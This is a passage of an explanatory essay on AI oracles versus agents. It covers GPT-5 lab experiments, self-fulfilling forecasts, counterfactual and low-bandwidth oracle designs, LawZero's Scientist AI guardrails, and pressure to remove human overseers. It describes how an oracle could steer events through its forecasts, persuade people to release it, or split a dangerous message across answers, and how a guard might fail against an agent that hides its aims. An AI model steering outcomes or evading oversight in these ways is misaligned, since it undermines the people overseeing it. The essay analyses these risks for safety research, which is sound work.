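OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the later project, with the company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes protein in a mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-up cells, and many other chemicals. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, software rejected any that the robots could not make, and the measurements went back to the model. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports that the best mixture cost $422 per gram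 of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record. The six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures, and the rest of the project's 36,000 came from other work.

The robots made the rounds much larger, but no faster. The six rounds took six months, while the scientists in the earlier project had needed a day or two for each of theirs. GPT-5 designed 7,502 mixtures in its first round, without any experimental data. The bandit theorems suggest that a learner with so many trials per round doesn't need many rounds if conditions stay the same.

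The second round gives the clearest sign that feedback helped. Using the results of the first round, GPT-5 needed only 1,656 new designs to find mixtures that cost less and produced about as much protein. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the staff had improved some of the chemical solutions during the first round.

Performance jumped in the fourth round, when several things changed at once. GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer, data-analysis software and the paper that described the previous record. Ginkgo's staff had also improved the cell extract and the DNA. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the jump came from each change or from the three earlier rounds of data.

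The fourth round also exposed a filter in the automated channel. Although no person chose what to report each day, somebody had decided in advance what the software would leave out. Until then, GPT-5 had received only protein yields. In the fourth round, it also received raw instrument readings, results from control samples, batch numbers for the chemicals, errors by the liquid-handling machines, and the actual length of each reaction. Without this information, the model could have mistaken the effect of a machine error for the effect of its own design.

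The robots' measurements were themselves a proxy. The robots tested mixtures in tiny wells, where less oxygen reaches the reaction, while the record price comes from larger tubes that people prepared by hand. Of the six finalists, the two that were cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the wells. If the researchers had judged by the wells alone, they might not have chosen the eventual winner.

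People also acted on GPT-5's advice about the laboratory itself. GPT-5 wrote in its early notes that repeated measurements of the same mixture differed widely, with a typical spread of more than 40 percent on some plates. The staff adjusted several solutions, and the median spread fell to 17 percent, which gave the system better feedback in every later round. GPT-5 also suggested chemicals that the laboratory did not stock, and the staff bought those they could find.

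### People who agree to report

In the December project, GPT-5 only gave advice and had no connection to any instrument, but it received results within a day or two. The scientists measured every reaction they ran, though they postponed some proposals because they lacked the materials. They sent GPT-5 the best results under a rule that didn't depend on anyone's mood or memory.

This worked because the scientists had agreed beforehand what to measure and when to report it. They also compared each reaction with the standard one, so a change in the colony count could be attributed to a change in the recipe. None of this required a tool, but it did require trained people willing to follow the system's instructions for several rounds.

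The shop owner could do the same by running the daily comparison with ordinary website software and pasting the results into the chat. The adviser would then learn as much each month as the system that edits the site directly. It would remain slower only on tasks where one trial a day is too few, or where results come in faster than a person can copy them.

Premise 4 must therefore assume both that the system has no tools and that nobody reports results to it as fully and promptly as a tool would. People who want a particular outcome, including a harmful one, have good reason to supply such reports. If someone asks for help with a fraud and describes every failed attempt in detail, keeping the system away from the internet does little to limit its trial and error.

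People who carefully report results to an AI system can still refuse its advice. The scientists, for example, could have declined to run a dangerous reaction. A system that acts through its own tools gets the same results without that check, unless someone builds one in.

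## Withholding feedback on purpose, and what it costs

An online shop owner who forgets to report the month's sales withholds feedback by accident. The AI adviser learns less about the effects of its advice, but its training has not changed. If it was rewarded in training for raising sales, it will still favour whatever words it predicts will raise them. The owner can restore the feedback at any time by sending the figures.

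Some researchers want developers to withhold feedback deliberately to remove a system's incentive to steer events. By this they mean any reward in training for the effects of its answers. Limiting what the system can learn doesn't remove that incentive. Suppose a bank promises a share analyst a bonus for accurate forecasts but won't reveal any results until she retires. She can't learn from her mistakes, but she still gains if a gloomy forecast triggers the sales that make it come true. Knowing about such effects doesn't create the incentive. A historian can learn a lot from studying how past forecasts moved prices and still gain nothing if prices move tomorrow.

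A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it brings about the outcome it predicts. Rubi and Johannes, in a forum post on AI oracles, warn that rewarding an oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to make such forecasts. If investors trust the oracle, they buy when it forecasts rising prices and sell when it forecasts falling ones, so either forecast would come true. In another of their examples, announcing an 80 percent chance of event A would make the chance 80 percent, while announcing 30 percent would make it 30. The 80 percent forecast has the lower expected squared error, 0.16 compared with 0.21, because it leaves the outcome less uncertain. An oracle that maximised accuracy would therefore announce 80 percent, even if A were something harmful, such as a bank run.

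### Rewards only for unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two ways to make an oracle safe. It assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. If the developer always switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to give the dangerous answer, but also no reason to give a useful one.

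Their counterfactual oracle solves this with a lottery. The oracle answers a question, and a random draw then hides a small share of the answers, say one in a hundred. Nobody ever reads a hidden answer. An automatic system waits until the outcome is known, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward. In the other 99 cases, the developer shuts the oracle down with no reward, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

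Reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays unread and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 always scores −4. An answer of 8 scores either 0 or −16, which averages −8, so the oracle does best by giving the honest average.

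Because I is zero whenever people read the answer, the oracle can earn a reward only when its answer can't influence anyone. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Persuading people to release it would earn nothing. The answer can also be any length, and one draw can cover many questions if the developer adds up their scores.

The design makes feedback sparse. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get feedback on 1,000 answers, and people can't use those 1,000 answers. But the lottery picks them without regard to the result, so they form a fair sample, unlike reports from a client who mentions only successes.

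Somebody also has to make sure the outcome becomes known even when nobody reads the answer. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment in the unread cases too. People who lose an answer they wanted must also resist asking again. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if a second oracle answers the same question, the first can base its forecast on how people will respond to the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect people to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words.

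Two companies could cause the same problem without breaking any rule. In an example by Rubi and Johannes, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, and their forecasts can converge on a self-fulfilling price.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers do read it, a company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a published forecast of 6 leads to a profit of

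0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8

As training went on, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but every published forecast still ended up too low by 30 percent of the company's undisturbed profit. More training can't correct this, because the network learns nothing from the forecasts that people read.

Suppose a network did learn from published forecasts. After a profit of 7.8, it would raise its forecast to 7.8, and the next profit would be 8.88. The forecast would keep rising until it reached 10.5, the only forecast that is still right after people read it, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. By then its forecasts would also have raised the company's profit by 75 percent compared with publishing no forecast. In this example, a system can't make its published forecasts accurate without also increasing its influence.

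Whether the error matters depends on the question. A forecast of tomorrow's rain is equally accurate whether or not anyone reads it. An investor who buys shares after the forecast comes out needs the figure 7.8, while a manager who wants to know how the company would have done without the forecast needs 6.

### Short answers and short rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer and lets the oracle learn from every result, but it restricts what the oracle can say. The developer either lists the permitted answers, perhaps just "yes" and "no", or allows only messages shorter than the shortest one that might be dangerous.

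For example, the oracle might have to pick, from a list of n companies, the one whose shares will do best over the next week. The developer reads the answer, acts on it if they wish, and waits for the week to end. The oracle then gets a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the rank of the company it picked, so the reward is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst.

Each answer has to be rewarded separately. Suppose the developer trusts any five-bit message, of which there are 32. Two such messages in a row allow 1,024 combinations, and some of those might be dangerous even though each half is harmless. An oracle whose reward covered both answers could give a poor first answer in order to complete a dangerous message with the second. Two oracles that each supply half of an answer create the same risk, unless the developer can score the first half and shut down the first oracle before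 starting the second.

Long-term rewards can also give an oracle an incentive to influence which questions people ask. Rubi and Johannes note that an oracle rewarded for its total accuracy over all future answers would benefit from any answer that led people to ask a rapid stream of easy questions. Rewarding the oracle only for its current answer removes this incentive, though training might still produce a system that pursues longer-term aims. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many training methods avoid producing such aims by default, but they know of no way to check.

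A low-bandwidth oracle still has some reason to steer events, because naming a company may push up its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

They also suggest a way to score advice when the result alone is weak evidence of its quality. If the oracle recommends one research project from a list, the developer can fund that project and another picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the recommended one did. The random project provides the comparison that the person with the bad back could not supply.

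### Learning about effects without a reward for them

A more recent proposal, Scientist AI, withholds much less information. It is a system that explains observations without pursuing goals. Its developer is LawZero, an organisation that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal argument for the safety of the system's central part, a predictor that gives the probability of a statement in a given context.

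Training pushes the predictor towards the probabilities that someone would reach by starting with broad prior beliefs and updating them correctly on a fixed dataset. The training must also be consequence-invariant, which informally means that nothing in it may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the predictor for what its answers bring about after release. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by checking how well each one's predictions turned out in use. Training on hearts or thumbs-up ratings would break this rule, because such training rewards answers for their effect on readers.

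Later versions may still learn what effects earlier answers had. If a published forecast moved a market, the developer can record this and include it, like any other fact, in a larger dataset for the next training run. Each new dataset is in effect another round of feedback. The next version may then predict such movements better, but training does not reward it for causing them.

This knowledge lets the predictor avoid the counterfactual oracle's error. If asked what the company would earn after a forecast of 6 was published, it should answer 7.8, provided its data show how investors react. A separate program can try other values until it finds 10.5, which stays correct after publication. If several forecasts would each come true if published, that program chooses among them using rules that people have written and can inspect, such as preferring the lowest predicted risk of harm.

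Bengio and colleagues put all such choices in this separate program, which they call the scaffold. Any agency the system needs belongs there, in explicit code that people can audit. The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the scaffold withholds the answer.

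The paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically, in terms of futures that the prior beliefs treat as interchangeable. Roughly, swapping two such futures must swap the predictor's answers too. In one example, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the system announces any chance of going up between 25 and 75 percent, that becomes the true chance, so a system with a target value could steer the number towards it.

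To steer towards 5, the system would have to announce a more than 50 percent chance of going up at every number below 5, including 3 and −3. But up and down are mirror images in this example, so an invariant predictor must give the same chance of going up at 3 as of going down at −3. If it announces a 60 percent chance of going up at 3, it has to announce 40 percent at −3, so it can't push the number towards 5 from both places. It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has.

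### Why training might not produce a dangerous predictor

Removing a reward for influence doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system without aims. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases where the oracle's own answers changed the outcome. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can therefore score the same in training. Bengio and colleagues would include in training questions about the effects of published predictions, along with small staged examples, and would block training signals from flowing back through those effects. They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

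Their argument concerns harms that take many wrong safety judgements, such as a gradual escape from human oversight. To cause one, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that fit together. Most predictors with the same overall error make their mistakes elsewhere, so dangerous ones should be rare. Training should also not seek them out, because it contains no signal that points towards harm. The paper's main theorem combines the last two points:

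Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, measured over the random starting points of training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

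To show how small R might be, the paper describes a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 errors. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call the 1 percent illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors often share a cause, and a single false belief about what harms such users could produce all 10,000. The example shows why coordinated errors could be rare, but isn't evidence of how rare they are.

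Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. A search for dangerous predictors could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data or the prior beliefs to produce a particular effect, and that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. Even an honest predictor could miss a danger that its data don't reveal.

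Parts of the design are still only requirements. The dataset has to separate direct observations from records of what people said, so that the predictor learns what is true and not just what people write, but Bengio and colleagues give no finished algorithm for this sorting. They also wouldn't start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train the predictor from scratch. The ban on selecting versions by their effects also rules out a common kind of quality control. A developer that withdrew a version after complaints and released another saved version would arguably be breaking the rule.

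The argument covers only dangers that arise within the predictor itself, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or several predictors that affect one another. Someone could still use the predictor inside an agent by acting on its answers and feeding the results back. The predictor would have no incentive to make the user's plan succeed, but the user would still get the benefit of trial and error.

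### The case for systems that choose their own trials

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the strongest case that such restrictions sacrifice too much performance. An agent can choose not to act, so it can match a tool where acting doesn't help and do better where it does. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act.

Choosing what to observe can also make learning much faster. In a simple problem Gwern cites, a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reach an error of ε, rather than on the order of 1/ε. Suppose a potter wants to find the hottest kiln temperature that won't crack a glaze, to within one degree in a 1,000-degree range. Testing random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 firings, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes about ten.

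Fixed data may also lack the cases that matter most. A record of random robot-arm movements, for example, may not contain a successful grip. Expert Go players rarely make foolish moves, so records of their games rarely show how to answer one. Gwern reports that Go programs trained only on human games can struggle against strategies too bad for any human player to have tried. DeepMind's AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves. It became better than any human only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from its human data.

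A learner can get some of these benefits without acting in the world. AlphaGo played its games inside a computer, and a system that only gives advice could practise the same way before its release. The system could also tell the potter which temperature to test next, and the ten firings would take no longer than if it ran the kiln itself.

Gwern's example from YouTube is harder to answer. YouTube's recommendation system had been predicting which video a user would watch next. The company then began training it on the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author said this brought the site's largest single-launch improvement in two years, because "we can really lead the users toward a different state". Consequence-invariant training rules out rewarding a system for such effects, so a company that adopted it would have to give up this gain.

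### How a slow person limits the whole process

Gwern also argues that a person who has to approve or carry out each step eventually determines the speed of the whole. The reasoning is known as Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for a share h of the time and the program becomes s times as fast, then

Speed-up of the whole = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

In Gwern's trading example, the overseer accounts for half the delay, so h is 0.5 and the whole process can never become more than twice as fast.

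| Speed-up of the program | Speed-up with the person still involved | Further speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 times |
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 101 times |

The last column shows why the pressure to remove people grows as the program gets faster. When the program is slow, removing the person only doubles the speed. Once the program is 100 times as fast, the person causes nearly all the remaining delay, and a firm might accept worse decisions to avoid that delay.

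The limit matters much less when results take a long time anyway. If a chemical reaction takes 24 hours and a scientist needs one hour to record the result and set up the next, removing the scientist shortens the cycle by only 4 percent. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution almost instantly and very cheaply, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Relying on people would therefore slow an automated mathematician far more than an automated biologist. Zitnik envisions scientists choosing which experiments to run while the AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses and records which one led to each result.

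Besides slowing a system down, people can make its results worse. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, the human players at first improved the results by choosing among the computers' suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, even slips of the mouse. The person reading an AI adviser's suggestions may likewise go from being a useful critic to approving everything and occasionally adding an error. But removing people also has risks. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system went wrong, as an example of how hard it is for people to step in before losses mount.

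Commercial use can also give a system feedback on its effects, even if its makers designed it as a tool. Google Maps, the standard example of a harmless adviser, receives location data from its users' phones, and Gwern assumes that it constantly tests variations on them to increase use. If so, Google has plentiful feedback on the app's advice and a reason to use it, and Gwern calls the app a "secret agent".

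### Whether the safety is worth the price

One reply accepts that agents will perform better and argues for restraint anyway. Steve's forum post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* assumes that researchers could build capable, honest oracles and asks whether competition would make such oracles pointless. He answers that someone will always be able to build a more powerful and less safe system, so society will eventually have to agree on a limit. Setting that limit at oracles would have two advantages. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work than removing the safeguards from an existing agent, and outside inspectors might be able to check a rule that the most capable systems may only put pixels on a screen.

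Steve added in 2022 that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking, but its arguments can still be judged on their merits. A commenter objected that a person can remain formally in charge without making much difference, and expected companies to insist that each upgrade was still an ordinary, narrow system, especially if holding back would help a competitor. The rule about pixels also doesn't restrict feedback, so a user can still give the oracle a closed loop by typing in every result.

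Coding agents that Lin and colleagues barred from running code repaired almost as many bugs as when they could run it. When feedback adds this little, a company loses little by using a system that can't test its own work, so the competitive pressure Gwern describes should be weak. The pressure should be strongest for tasks such as trading or holding an audience's attention, where conditions change quickly and each result is easy to collect.

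An AI system can also choose useful experiments without being an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how Scientist AI could propose them. The system holds several theories that fit the data so far, predicts what each implies for a possible experiment, and favours experiments whose results would best distinguish the theories. People run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the process repeats. Because each round of proposals depends on earlier results, this recovers much of what the potter gained by testing the middle of the range. People still need time to run the experiments, and they can refuse one.

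The paper also proposes using the predictor to guard an agent, which would address the slow overseer problem. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of harm under any reasonable reading of the safety rules, and software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In Gwern's trading example, a guard that needed a hundredth of the person's time would raise the limit on the total speed-up from 2 to 200. But the paper says the guard must be at least as capable as the system it checks, so it may not be that fast or that cheap to run. The paper also leaves open whether a guard could reliably stop an agent that hides its aims.

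### What developers are building

The 2026 evidence on whether developers keep any strong system advice-only is indirect, but it suggests they are giving systems more feedback. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) survey AI in research and describe a move from assistants that handle single tasks to systems that plan experiments, run them and use the results to choose the next ones. They expect people to keep choosing the problems, judging the results and taking responsibility for them. OpenAI's two biology projects also moved from having scientists run GPT-5's experiments by hand to having robots run them automatically.

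LawZero is the clearest exception, since it wants to build a powerful system without training it to act. But it doesn't intend the system only for human readers. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a non-agentic AI that would monitor, evaluate and block the models that companies already run. In that role it would not be advice-only, because software would act on its verdicts without a person reading them first. Its safety would then have to come from its training and the audited code around it, since no person could reject a bad answer before the software acted on it.
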